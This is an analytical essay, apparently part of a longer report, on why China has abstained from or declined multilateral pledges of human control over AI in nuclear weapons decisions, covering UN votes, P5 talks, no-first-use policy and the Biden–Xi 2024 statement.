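Of the five nuclear-weapon states, China abstained on the resolution and the other four voted against it. This does not fit well with the common picture of China as the holdout among the five. Britain and France opposed the resolution even though it cited their own policy with approval, and the United States opposed it even though it cited the US agreement with China. China still did not vote in favour, although the resolution cited Xi's affirmation as an example for other states to follow.

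China's abstention looks less distinctive alongside the others. In committee, all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained, as did Japan and Ukraine. The abstainers included the Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, and Spain, which would host the third a few months later. Japan's delegate said the issue called for a balance between the risks of AI and its opportunities. Many of the abstaining governments depend on American nuclear weapons for their defence and may not have wanted to vote against Washington's position. China had no such reason, so it presumably abstained for a different one.

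The Assembly also voted separately on paragraphs of the resolution, including a preamble paragraph expressing concern that malfunctions, intrusion, biased data or hallucinations could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state could oppose this paragraph and still accept human control. Switzerland supported the resolution but abstained on the paragraph because it thought the drafters had confused the flaws of AI with those of digital systems in general. South Korea voted against the paragraph but abstained on the whole text.

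China's abstention on the agenda paragraph is harder to explain by wording, because that paragraph only commits the Assembly to take the subject up again. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the resolution but voted to keep it on the agenda. China did not, even though it prefers the UN as the place to make rules for AI. It may have seen no point in supporting a second discussion based on a text it had not accepted. Even so, this vote is the hardest to reconcile with its general position.

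No separate vote took place on the demand for human control, so there is no direct evidence of how China would have voted on it.

### What the delegations said

Russia made the fullest case against the resolution. Its delegate argued on 30 October that states should not separate nuclear AI from wider questions of strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should discuss it primarily among themselves. The delegate also called the initiative premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Six months later, Russia called human judgment decisive in its own nuclear affairs without defining the term.

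The British, French and American delegates explained their votes on other nuclear drafts at that meeting but did not mention Mexico's. Australia's delegate spoke in support of it, welcoming the signal that other states expect human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and transparency about nuclear doctrine. The delegate also pointed out that the resolution backs what China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already committed to. Australia described the text in terms of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the narrow part of it, and China could have voted yes on that generous reading.

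Russia ended its statement by urging others to vote against the draft. The Chinese delegate spoke next and did not mention the draft, speaking only about a Japanese resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, which China said it would vote against. China objected to the resolution's reference to the three states with the largest arsenals, which it saw as a way for one "nuclear superpower" to avoid its own duty to disarm. It also objected to passages on transparency that, in its view, imposed uniform standards on countries in different situations.

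When China strongly objected to a nuclear text, it said so and voted no. It did neither on Mexico's draft, which suggests that its objection was milder or its views were mixed.

The complaint about transparency may help explain China's position, given its view that such measures must be voluntary. Mexico's draft asked nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines showing how they keep people in control of their command systems, which are among the most secret parts of a nuclear force. The sponsors softened the request with a voluntary clause on informing other states and an exception for national security. China may have considered this enough not to vote no, but not enough to vote yes. That would fit what it said about the Japanese text, but China did not make the connection itself.

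RSIS regards the resolution as a key platform for continuing dialogue on the role of humans in command systems that use AI. The resolution put the item on the agenda, but none of the nine states that run nuclear command systems voted for it.

### The general resolutions on military AI

The Assembly has also adopted two resolutions on military AI as a whole, and China treated them differently. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), resolution 79/239, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It also encourages states to keep assessing the risks and requests that the Secretary-General collect governments' views in a report.

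The preamble to that resolution mentions human judgment and control over the use of force as one kind of safeguard. The text does not contain the word "nuclear". Only North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in December 2024.

A year later, in resolution 80/58, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the vote as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China is not among the states that voted no or abstained, so it probably voted yes. It is unlikely to have skipped the vote, because it voted on the nuclear resolution at the same meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*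 (2025) does not list China among the delegations that explained their position on this text.

France and the United Kingdom are missing from the same two lists. If they also voted yes, as seems likely, China, France and the United Kingdom all supported a general text on military AI on the same day that they withheld support from the one on nuclear command. China abstained on the nuclear text, and the other two voted against it. The nuclear subject, or what Mexico's text demanded on it, evidently made a difference to all three. Russia and the United States opposed both resolutions, so it is harder to attribute their votes on the nuclear text to anything specific in it.

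China also abstained that day on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia and the United States again voted against. In the resolution, the Assembly encouraged governments to finish drafting elements of a possible instrument on such weapons, with a view to future negotiations.

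On this evidence, China was comfortable with UN texts calling for discussion of military AI but more hesitant about those pressing for limits on particular weapons or command systems. Unlike Russia and the United States, however, it did not vote against any of the three resolutions on military AI that the Assembly adopted that day.

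## AI in the talks among the five nuclear-weapon states

When Russia opposed Mexico's resolution in October 2025, it argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss AI in nuclear command mainly among themselves. Five of them already have a forum for this, the P5 process. China has an equal say there, so it would help draft any joint text rather than accept or decline one drafted by others. The five have not issued a statement on human control, and there is little public evidence that they have tried.

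### How the P5 process works

Britain's defence secretary proposed the talks in February 2008, and the first conference took place in London in September 2009, according to documents in the NPT Briefing Book's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). Officials discussed verification, nuclear accidents and ways to share information about their doctrines. The five wanted the talks to continue regardless of the state of world politics, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Potential of the P5 Process*. Some countries without nuclear weapons complained of a "cartel", though most welcomed the effort.

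The five take turns as coordinator, usually for about a year. The coordinator convenes the meetings and may publish a short account of them. Participants range from technical experts to deputy ministers, but the heads of state have never met in this format. The five meet infrequently and in private. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Editorial Preface* (2026), they issued regular joint positions until 2016. Since then, outsiders have mostly relied on what the coordinator chooses to release.

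The process also has an expert track and a Young Professionals Network. The five states agreed in December 2021 to pilot the network, which brings together younger academics and members of civil society from their countries to generate ideas. It would be an easy place to discuss AI, since its members' statements don't commit any government. China hosted meetings of both groups during its latest term as coordinator but did not publish their topics.

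China led the five nuclear-weapon states' work on a glossary of nuclear terms, one of the few things they have produced together. The first edition came out around the 2015 NPT review, and the five endorsed a second in December 2021. A third edition could define "human control", which would answer Russia's complaint that governments have not agreed on what the term means. It would also suit China, which has put more than a decade into the project.

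### The joint statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states issued a statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. They timed it for an NPT review conference that was due to open the next day, but the pandemic delayed the conference until August. They affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first endorsed in 1985.

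China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits "the active efforts of China" for the statement. This is China's own account, but it is believable because China had issued much the same sentence with Russia in June 2021. China also accepted a compromise on doctrine, as the leaders wrote that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", which falls well short of China's no-first-use policy. So China can join a text looser than its own policy, at least when it has helped write it.

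The statement has no clause on AI or human control. The closest passage is a promise by each state to strengthen its "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". A launch caused by a software error would be unintended, so the passage covers one of the feared outcomes of AI. But it lets each government choose its own measures, which could include more automation.

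France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their own pledge of human control less than seven months after the January statement. It is not publicly known whether any of them had proposed including such a pledge in that statement.

### What is known about AI on the agenda

The United States has publicly suggested the P5 process as a place for a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons at least twice. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, proposed that the five states start by notifying each other of missile launches. Breaking Defense reported that he thought this small step could build momentum for others, including "maintaining a human in the loop" for the command and use of nuclear weapons.

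Paul Dean was more direct in May 2024, when he asked China and Russia to match the Western commitment and added that a statement would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China's defence ministry did not immediately respond to the news agency's request for comment. Neither China nor Russia is known to have responded publicly to the P5 suggestion, and it is unclear whether American officials ever privately proposed a draft to them.

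The published accounts of the meetings since early 2024 contain very little:

| Meeting | Coordinator | What the governments published |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, February 2024 | Russia | That the meeting took place |
| Geneva, July 2024 | Russia | That it took place, and that China would take over |
| Dubai, December 2024 | China | Nuclear doctrines; China later added strategic risks and "other issues" |
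| Two meetings by December 2025 | United Kingdom | Doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, practical steps to reduce risk |
| Casablanca, April 2026 | Probably the United Kingdom | No official account found |
| New York, October 2026 | France | Nothing on content or outcome |

China coordinated the talks from August 2024 to August 2025. It convened a meeting in Dubai on 4 December 2024, less than three weeks after Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. With all five governments present and wording the United States had already accepted, China had a good opportunity as chair to seek a five-power version of the statement, if it wanted one.

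China's press release after the Dubai meeting mentioned only a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines". In its 2026 report to NPT members, the foreign ministry listed the subjects as nuclear policy, strategic risks and other issues. Either description could include AI, since a state's policy on who decides to use nuclear weapons is part of its doctrine. But the report set out the Biden–Xi sentence two paragraphs earlier and did not connect it with the Dubai meeting. The ministry readily claims credit for the 2022 statement, so it would have had good reason to mention a Chinese proposal on the subject. China probably did not push seriously for such a proposal, though it may have raised the matter informally.

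China also had reasons to wait. Biden had only weeks left in office, and China could not know whether Donald Trump would stand by the sentence. The Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) shows that the American policy continued under Trump. In March 2026, after China's term had ended, Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, told Congress that AI would not replace the human decision-making "critical to advising and executing" the President's decisions.

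The United Kingdom took over in September 2025. It had promised human control in its defence AI strategy three years earlier and had encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to do the same, so it was a natural sponsor for a joint pledge. Its account of its term does not mention AI either. After the Casablanca meeting, diplomatic sources told the Association that the five were unlikely to issue a joint statement at the coming review conference. At the conference, the pledge of human control again came from only France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

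France's foreign minister then listed the subjects that the five would be urged to discuss in 2026: reducing strategic risks, halting production of fissile material for weapons, the nuclear test ban and talks on strategic stability. AI is not on the list, although it could fall under strategic risks. Officials from the five met in New York in the week of 5 October. A month later, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reported that diplomats had confirmed the meeting to the association only anonymously and that none of the governments had described it.

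The evidence of discussion outside government is clearer. The Normandy P5 Initiative, which two research organisations started in 2021, brings together non-government experts from the same five countries. They discussed AI in nuclear command in Geneva in December 2023 and again online in June 2024, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). So Chinese and Russian specialists were willing to discuss the topic, but they did not speak for their governments, and the initiative is separate from the official process.

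### The case for a five-power pledge

Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, proposed in October that the five states negotiate a binding declaration on effective human control over the use of nuclear weapons, together with best practices for managing the risks of AI. Pakistan has also urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle of human control.

The five nuclear-weapon states could issue a modest joint statement on human control without changing their declared policies, because each has already accepted human control in some form. The statement could leave out the parts of the 2022 working paper that were hard for China to accept, and it would not come from Western allies alone. Russia would have difficulty objecting to the five-state talks as the venue.

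The pledges on targeting are a useful precedent. China and Russia declared in 1994 that they would not aim their strategic nuclear weapons at each other, and China and the United States did the same in 1998. In May 2000, all five states announced that their nuclear weapons were not targeted at any country, and they repeated this in the January 2022 statement. The Biden–Xi sentence on human control could likewise grow from a commitment by two states into one by all five, an outcome China has already shown it favors.

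The precedent also shows that such a pledge guarantees little. Outsiders cannot check where a missile is aimed or who approves its launch, and a crew can change the target quickly. The 2022 statement offered no stronger guarantee, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks after endorsing it.

The New Agenda Coalition, a group of states without nuclear weapons that press for disarmament, called the 2022 statement a necessary effort but warned that risk reduction with no direct link to disarmament feeds "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". It might give the same warning about a pledge on AI. But Mexico, Brazil and Ireland, which belong to the group, sponsored the General Assembly resolution on nuclear command, so they evidently think human control is worth asking for before disarmament happens.

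Even so, a joint sentence would have some value. Other NPT members could ask all five states the same questions about what they had promised, instead of comparing five separate wordings. Kimball's idea of adding best practices would be more useful because it would require the governments to discuss which steps need a person, but it would also be much harder to negotiate.

### What stands in the way

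A joint pledge on AI would require all five states to agree, and they have struggled to agree on anything new. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* reports that Russia, "and to a lesser extent China", resisted additional risk reduction measures, though both had recently become more willing to discuss specific tools. It also describes the exchanges on doctrine as largely static, with officials giving formal presentations that do little to test how others might misread their forces. A pledge on AI would need more practical discussions.

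The war in Ukraine has made joint statements politically difficult, especially for France and the United Kingdom. The P5 process continued, and Russia itself coordinated it in 2023 and 2024. But the United States broke off its separate strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion. China declined to continue nuclear arms control talks with the United States after one meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. This left the P5 process with little support from the bilateral talks where governments usually work out difficult points.

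A dispute over nuclear testing has taken up more of the agenda. The United States accuses China of conducting a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American tests. China says it has kept to its testing moratorium. On 8 October 2026, in the same week as the New York meeting, the American official Christopher Yeaw repeated the accusation at a public event that several diplomats called "confrontational". American officials also say they have held quiet talks with China on the margins of P5 meetings about testing and the size of China's arsenal. The dispute gives the two governments a reason to keep meeting, but it leaves less time and goodwill for a pledge on AI.

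The United States has proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability, which Britain strongly supports. According to the Arms Control Association, China has not embraced the proposal, partly because it takes no account of China's proposal for a no-first-use treaty. The association also found it unclear how the talks would differ from the P5 process. If the Western governments present human control as a first step towards these talks, China may well treat it as part of a package, as it may have done with the 2022 working paper.

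China's position on talks has since become less rigid. On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced that their countries would hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. This is the clearest sign so far that China may discuss nuclear risks with both countries outside the P5 process. The dialogue is not yet a negotiation, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable for it.

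In the full text of *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), the three presidents repeated the statement that nuclear war cannot be won but did not mention AI or human control. Human control would be an easy subject for the new dialogue because all three governments have already endorsed some version of it. But France and the United Kingdom, which helped write the broad wording, would not take part, so a three-way text would more likely resemble the narrow wording.

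The five could probably agree on the narrow wording too. The United States accepted it with China in 2024 without giving up its broader pledge, and France and the United Kingdom could do the same. Russia may be harder to persuade, given its vote against the General Assembly resolution and its reported opposition at the 2026 NPT review. The absence of a five-power pledge is therefore weak evidence about China's position, since another state could block a pledge that China was ready to join.

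## China's stated position: no-first-use and UN-led rules

China's own papers are a better guide to its position than the lack of a five-power text. It has written at length about nuclear risk, mainly for NPT meetings, and about military AI, mainly for other UN bodies. In the nuclear papers it mainly asks for a promise of no-first-use, and in the AI papers it asks for human control of weapons in general. Only one of the main papers mentions human control of nuclear weapons. China has not said publicly that these positions led it to decline particular texts, though they would give it reasons to.

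### The case for no-first-use

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In January 1994 it sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty that would have bound all five to the same promise. Only Russia agreed to a limited version, declaring jointly with China later that year that neither would use nuclear weapons first against the other.

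The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) contains a newer outline of a treaty in which each party would undertake not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances". The treaty would run indefinitely and allow no reservations, though a party could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The outline has no provisions on verification. China would also accept a joint political statement, which should be easier to negotiate.

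*Give Full Play to the Role of the NPT* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the no-first-use promise the "logical first step" in carrying out the five leaders' joint statement of January 2022. China used the phrase again in its 2026 list of elements, which left out AI. The reasoning seems to be that if the five agree that nuclear war must never be fought, they should begin by giving up any plan to start one.

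This argument is strong when applied to human control. A president could deliberate for a week without using a computer, then order a nuclear strike on a country that had used only conventional weapons, and would still have kept the pledge of human control in both its broad and narrow wordings. Humans ordered both nuclear attacks in history. A pledge about who decides does not change a state's doctrine on when nuclear use is acceptable, and four of the five nuclear-weapon states have doctrines that allow first use.

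In *Remarks by Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Side Event “Nuclear Risk Reduction”*, which does not mention AI, the Chinese diplomat Shen (2024) called no-first-use the most effective measure for reducing nuclear risks. He did not deny that "guardrails" are useful for managing a crisis, but said that preventing the crisis should come first. He also accused some countries of hypocrisy for provoking confrontations and then asking for guardrails to contain them.

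A mutual no-first-use treaty might relieve some of the pressure to use AI in nuclear command. Governments want faster warning and faster decisions partly because they fear losing their weapons or their leaders in a first strike. If they believed that no nuclear first strike was coming, they could give a person more time to check an alarm. China has not made this argument, although it would be the most natural link between its nuclear papers and its AI papers. The argument would be incomplete, because the treaty would not forbid a conventional attack on nuclear forces.

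The value of China's no-first-use pledge depends partly on whether other governments believe it. Alessandro Pascolini, in *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* (University of Padova Human Rights Centre), calls the policy unverifiable without details of how the armed forces carry it out, and other analysts doubt that it would hold in a war. Sun (2025), in *Statement on Nuclear Disarmament*, said that a mutual treaty would answer American and European doubts about credibility. A treaty would make breaking the pledge more politically damaging. But the treaty China has outlined would not let anyone check compliance, so it would not resolve most of Pascolini's objection.

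### What no-first-use leaves out

No-first-use limits the circumstances in which a leader may order a nuclear attack, while human control requires that a person give the order. A state can promise both, as China does, so even a sound case for no-first-use is not a case against human control.

Other governments and campaigners also support no-first-use and UN-led rules. In 2023 eleven states without nuclear weapons listed no-first-use as an interim step in a wider paper on nuclear risks, according to Salisbury CND's *NPT States parties call for No-First-Use policies*. Four of them (Austria, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico) later submitted the 2025 General Assembly draft on AI in nuclear command. In a statement prepared for an NPT meeting in 2024, civil society groups called for both China's no-first-use proposal and American proposals on risk reduction, according to Salisbury CND's *The NPT*.

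No-first-use also does little to prevent a launch by mistake. Suppose all five states had joined China's treaty and a faulty warning system in one of them reported a hundred incoming warheads. Its leader would conclude that another party had already broken the treaty and that retaliation was allowed, and would order a nuclear first strike in good faith. A state that waits for the first explosions before retaliating runs much less of this risk, but China's outline would not require it to wait. A technical fault or a disobedient crew could also cause a launch under any doctrine.

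The *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes ten proposals. The first is about no-first-use. The second asks nuclear-weapon states to lower the alert status of their weapons and to "avoid accidental or unauthorized launches". So China accepts that some dangers need their own measures, whatever a state's doctrine. A sentence on human control would have fitted easily into the second proposal.

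The ministry later cut back these requests, which are the part of its programme closest to human control. Its 2025 working paper repeats the request on accidental launches but omits the one on alert status, and its 2026 list of elements omits both. The ministry probably had not abandoned them, since it also asked delegates in 2026 to discuss the 2023 paper.

### Undiminished security for all

China's second argument, made in the ministry's 2023 paper, is that there are "no universally applicable measures to reduce nuclear risks" because the five states' nuclear capabilities, policies and security environments vary so widely. China concludes that states should agree on measures voluntarily and by consensus.

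This position rests on a principle that Chinese diplomats call "undiminished security for all". In its 2025 working paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that disarmament should not give any country or group an advantage over others "at any stage". Under this principle, the final result must be fair, and each step toward it must leave every state at least as secure as before.

A hypothetical example shows why a smaller nuclear power might insist on this. Suppose one state has 4,000 warheads, another has 400, and both accept the same rule requiring them to disclose where they keep them. Each could then plan an attack that destroys 95 per cent of the other's force, leaving the larger state with 200 warheads and the smaller one with 20. If each also had missile defences that could stop 30 warheads, the larger state could still retaliate with 170, but the smaller one would have lost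 its deterrent because none of its warheads would get through.

The example also helps to explain why China so often brings up missile defence when others want to discuss transparency. Secrecy about numbers and locations gives a small force some of the protection that a large force gets from its size. Sun noted in 2025 that the United States and Russia hold 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. In October 2026 Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told the General Assembly's First Committee that China's force was not remotely on the same scale as theirs, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026).

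The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) gives priority to transparency about "intentions and policies" and presents China's no-first-use promise as the most practical example. Critics consider this insufficient because China is quickly enlarging its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper gives only limited insight into the reasons for that build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought that more detail had never been likely.

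The argument is reasonable for warhead numbers, missile locations and inspections, but much weaker for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state with 400 warheads can leave that decision to a person as easily as a state with 4,000, and saying so reveals no military secret. Such a statement is clearly the kind of transparency about intentions that China recommends, and it is close to universally applicable.

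The broad wording is a harder case because a government could not show that people control every critical step without exposing its command system, which is more dangerous for a state with fewer weapons and backup systems. But governments did not have to prove anything to endorse the Blueprint for Action in Seoul. China could have endorsed the broad wording and kept the details secret, as the other nuclear-weapon states do, and the only risk would have been follow-up questions.

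China's two arguments also conflict, because a no-first-use treaty with no reservations is itself a uniform measure for five unequal states. The other four want to keep the option of first use because of their own security environments. The United States, for example, extends nuclear protection to allies who fear a conventional attack, while China has no such commitments. China could correctly answer that its treaty requires no disclosures and so makes nobody's forces easier to find. But several American allies would say that the treaty left them less secure, which the principle of undiminished security is meant to prevent.

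### Small steps and the larger one

If human control and no-first-use are compatible, China could accept the easier pledge on human control now and keep asking for no-first-use. China objects that small steps can take the place of large ones. Shen warned that some countries promote risk reduction to "shift the topic" and avoid their duty to disarm. A year later, Sun was slightly more accommodating, saying that risk reduction and transparency "can be discussed" but must not become the core of the NPT review or replace disarmament.

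This worry is serious because a review conference has only four weeks and limited goodwill. If its main achievement is a sentence on AI, the nuclear-weapon states can claim success without giving up any weapons or changing their doctrine. Sun put the planned cost of modernising American nuclear forces at 1.7 trillion dollars, and a government spending that much would surely welcome an easy way to look responsible. China also directs the complaint at countries under the American nuclear umbrella, which in its view present themselves as champions of disarmament while discouraging Washington from adopting no-first-use.

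The 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States gives this some support because it combined the pledge of human control with a doctrine that allows first use. The New Agenda Coalition has a similar concern about risk reduction.

Still, withholding support for smaller steps has not brought China closer to the five-power treaty it has sought since 1994. In October 2026, after another failed review conference, Li was still calling for early negotiations, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：核武器用不得 核战争打不得* (2026). China's refusal gives it little leverage because the United States and its allies can publish their own pledges of human control without China.

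China has also been willing to take small steps, such as the five-power pledge on targeting and the 2022 joint statement. It affirmed human control of nuclear weapons with Biden even though the United States kept its first-use policy. China still asked for no-first-use afterwards, and there is no sign that these steps weakened the request.

Drafters can also address this concern in the text, as they did in Seoul and at the General Assembly by referring to a world without nuclear weapons. China could have asked for stronger wording, such as a statement that human control is no substitute for disarmament or no-first-use, but it is not known to have done so.

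The fear of substitution therefore explains why China would not make human control a priority or help its rivals celebrate it, but it is a weaker reason for declining a text that others have already written.

### Rules made at the United Nations

China's third argument is about who writes the rules on military AI. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls for a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus, and for developed countries to help developing ones build their capacity to govern AI. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for developing countries to have more say and supports UN discussions on a new international institution for AI. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of the technology.

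In the white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote more bluntly that codes of conduct drawn up by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal norms, and must not become an excuse for "sanctioning and suppressing other nations". For example, a few rich countries could define responsible military AI in a way that fits what they already do, and later cite that definition when they refuse to sell chips or software to a country outside the group. Even a non-binding text could be used this way. States that had no part in writing the rules would also have less reason to follow them.

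China's preference for UN-led rules is a good reason to stay out of the American political declaration. It applies less well to REAIM, because China endorsed the first summit's text. It also does not explain China's abstention on resolution 80/23, which was a UN text.

For nuclear weapons, China does not apply its principle that every state should be included. It wants the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to negotiate no-first-use among themselves, and in the white paper it praises the P5 process as an important platform. This is sensible, since only states with nuclear weapons can promise not to use them first. The same reasoning applies to human control, because only those states can keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The case for including every state is much stronger for drones and targeting software, which almost any army may soon have, than for nuclear command.

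The UN route is also slow. China regards the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty, as the proper place to discuss autonomous weapons, but the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes serious divisions there over what to ban and what to regulate. On the broader topic of military AI, the Secretary-General published a first report only in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. A government might be content with this route if it wanted broad agreement or was in no hurry, but it would be unlikely to rely on it alone if it wanted rules soon.

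### What the papers say about human control

China has called for human control of weapons since at least December 2021, seven months before the three Western governments published their nuclear pledge. It repeated the call in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' contribution to the Secretary-General's report. At the First Committee in October 2026, Sun Xiaobo listed human control first among four principles for military AI, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

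| Date | Document | On AI or weapons in general | On nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", with "human suspension at any time" | Nothing |
| August 2023 | Working paper on nuclear risks | Emerging technologies need assessment and UN rules | Avoid accidental launches; nothing on human control |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI "always remains under human control" | Nothing |
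| July 2024 | No-first-use initiative | Nothing | Nothing on human control |
| April 2025 | Submission on military AI | "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control" | Nothing |
| April 2025 | NPT working paper | AI can help the peaceful use of nuclear energy | Avoid accidental launches; nothing on human control |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | "All relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Nothing specific |
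| April 2026 | National report to the NPT conference | Develop military AI prudently | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| October 2026 | Sun's First Committee speech | "Relevant weapons systems must remain under human control" | No link to AI reported |

The 2021 paper makes it doubtful that the general phrase covers nuclear missiles, even though they are weapon systems. China submitted the paper under the convention on conventional weapons and asked for efforts to ensure that a human could suspend a weapon at any time, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight. China was more likely thinking of drones and other autonomous weapons. It left the request for suspension out of its 2025 submission and the white paper, which makes the later versions easier to apply to nuclear missiles but also less demanding.

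China published the white paper a year after Xi and Biden had affirmed human control of nuclear weapons. The paper was a good opportunity to be specific because it covers both nuclear policy and military AI, but neither section repeats the Biden–Xi sentence. The long nuclear passage describes central command and safeguards against accidental launch, and the AI section includes the sentence on "relevant" weapons.

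China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did include that sentence five months later, in a paragraph about work with Russia and the United States on strategic stability. The description of how China commands its own nuclear forces comes twenty paragraphs earlier and does not refer to the sentence. China thus told the NPT members that it had agreed with Washington on human control, but did not say what the agreement means for its own chain of command.

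## The view that China prefers to settle the matter with Washington

China's 2026 report to NPT members describes human control over nuclear use as something two presidents settled between them. One explanation of China's conduct, which takes this account at face value, is that China largely accepts the principle but does not want to endorse texts that the United States and its allies drafted. On this view, China would rather affirm the principle leader to leader, where Washington has to treat it as an equal and may give it something in return.

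No analyst seems to have made this whole argument in one place. It is an inference from the record, with some support from specialists writing about other subjects. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the Biden–Xi sentence an important point of convergence, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Her remark is consistent with the claim that China has little objection to the principle of human control.

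Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University said Chinese officials leave American crisis calls unanswered because nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. If she is right, a sentence about nuclear weapons would have to come from Xi and the people around him, and a Chinese delegation at a summit in Seoul would have had little room to agree to one. But neither Freeman nor Saalman applied this explanation to the multilateral texts.

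### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. They agreed to restore military contacts, which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. They did not pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, although press reports had suggested they would.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, less than two weeks after Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western pledge. They produced no joint statement. Afterwards, the United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

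That protest is early evidence for the bargaining part of the view, because China raised its grievance about technology controls at a meeting on safety. In the same talks, though, China called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, which it would not have needed to do if it wanted to settle everything with Washington.

In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI for civilian uses, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. So American authorship alone does not stop China from supporting a text, at least when the subject is civilian and the United States reciprocates.

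China ended nuclear talks with Washington in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, as Davenport (2026) recalls in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, but continued to discuss AI. The two governments could therefore still use the AI talks to agree on a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons.

China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit in September, two months before the meeting in Lima. If Chinese and American officials were already working on a sentence for their presidents, an endorsement in Seoul would have committed China before the presidents met. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but there is no public evidence that drafting had begun by September.

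### The two accounts of the Lima meeting

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their last meeting before Biden left office. They issued no joint statement, and each government published its own account.

Both accounts include the sentence on human control in matching terms and attribute it to the two presidents together. They also agree on the surrounding sentences about AI safety and the prudent development of military AI. The White House presented these statements as building on the Geneva dialogue and on the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions. Officials had almost certainly settled the wording in advance, because the two accounts differ widely elsewhere.

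The American account focuses on Biden's complaints, including those about China's support for Russia's arms industry, its trade practices and its conduct in the South China Sea. The Chinese account highlights four "red lines" that Xi told the United States not to cross: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. China regularly cites its right to development when it objects to American limits on selling it advanced chips.

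This is good evidence for the view that China wanted recognition. Xi could present himself as one of two leaders responsible for preventing a catastrophe and, in the same document, tell the other what he must not do. In Seoul, China would have been one of about sixty governments adopting a text from a summit hosted by an American ally.

Any other gain for China is harder to find. Neither account records an American concession in exchange for the sentence. Sixteen days later, the Biden administration again tightened its controls on chip exports to China, so if Xi had hoped for goodwill on technology, he got very little.

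### Paragraph 33

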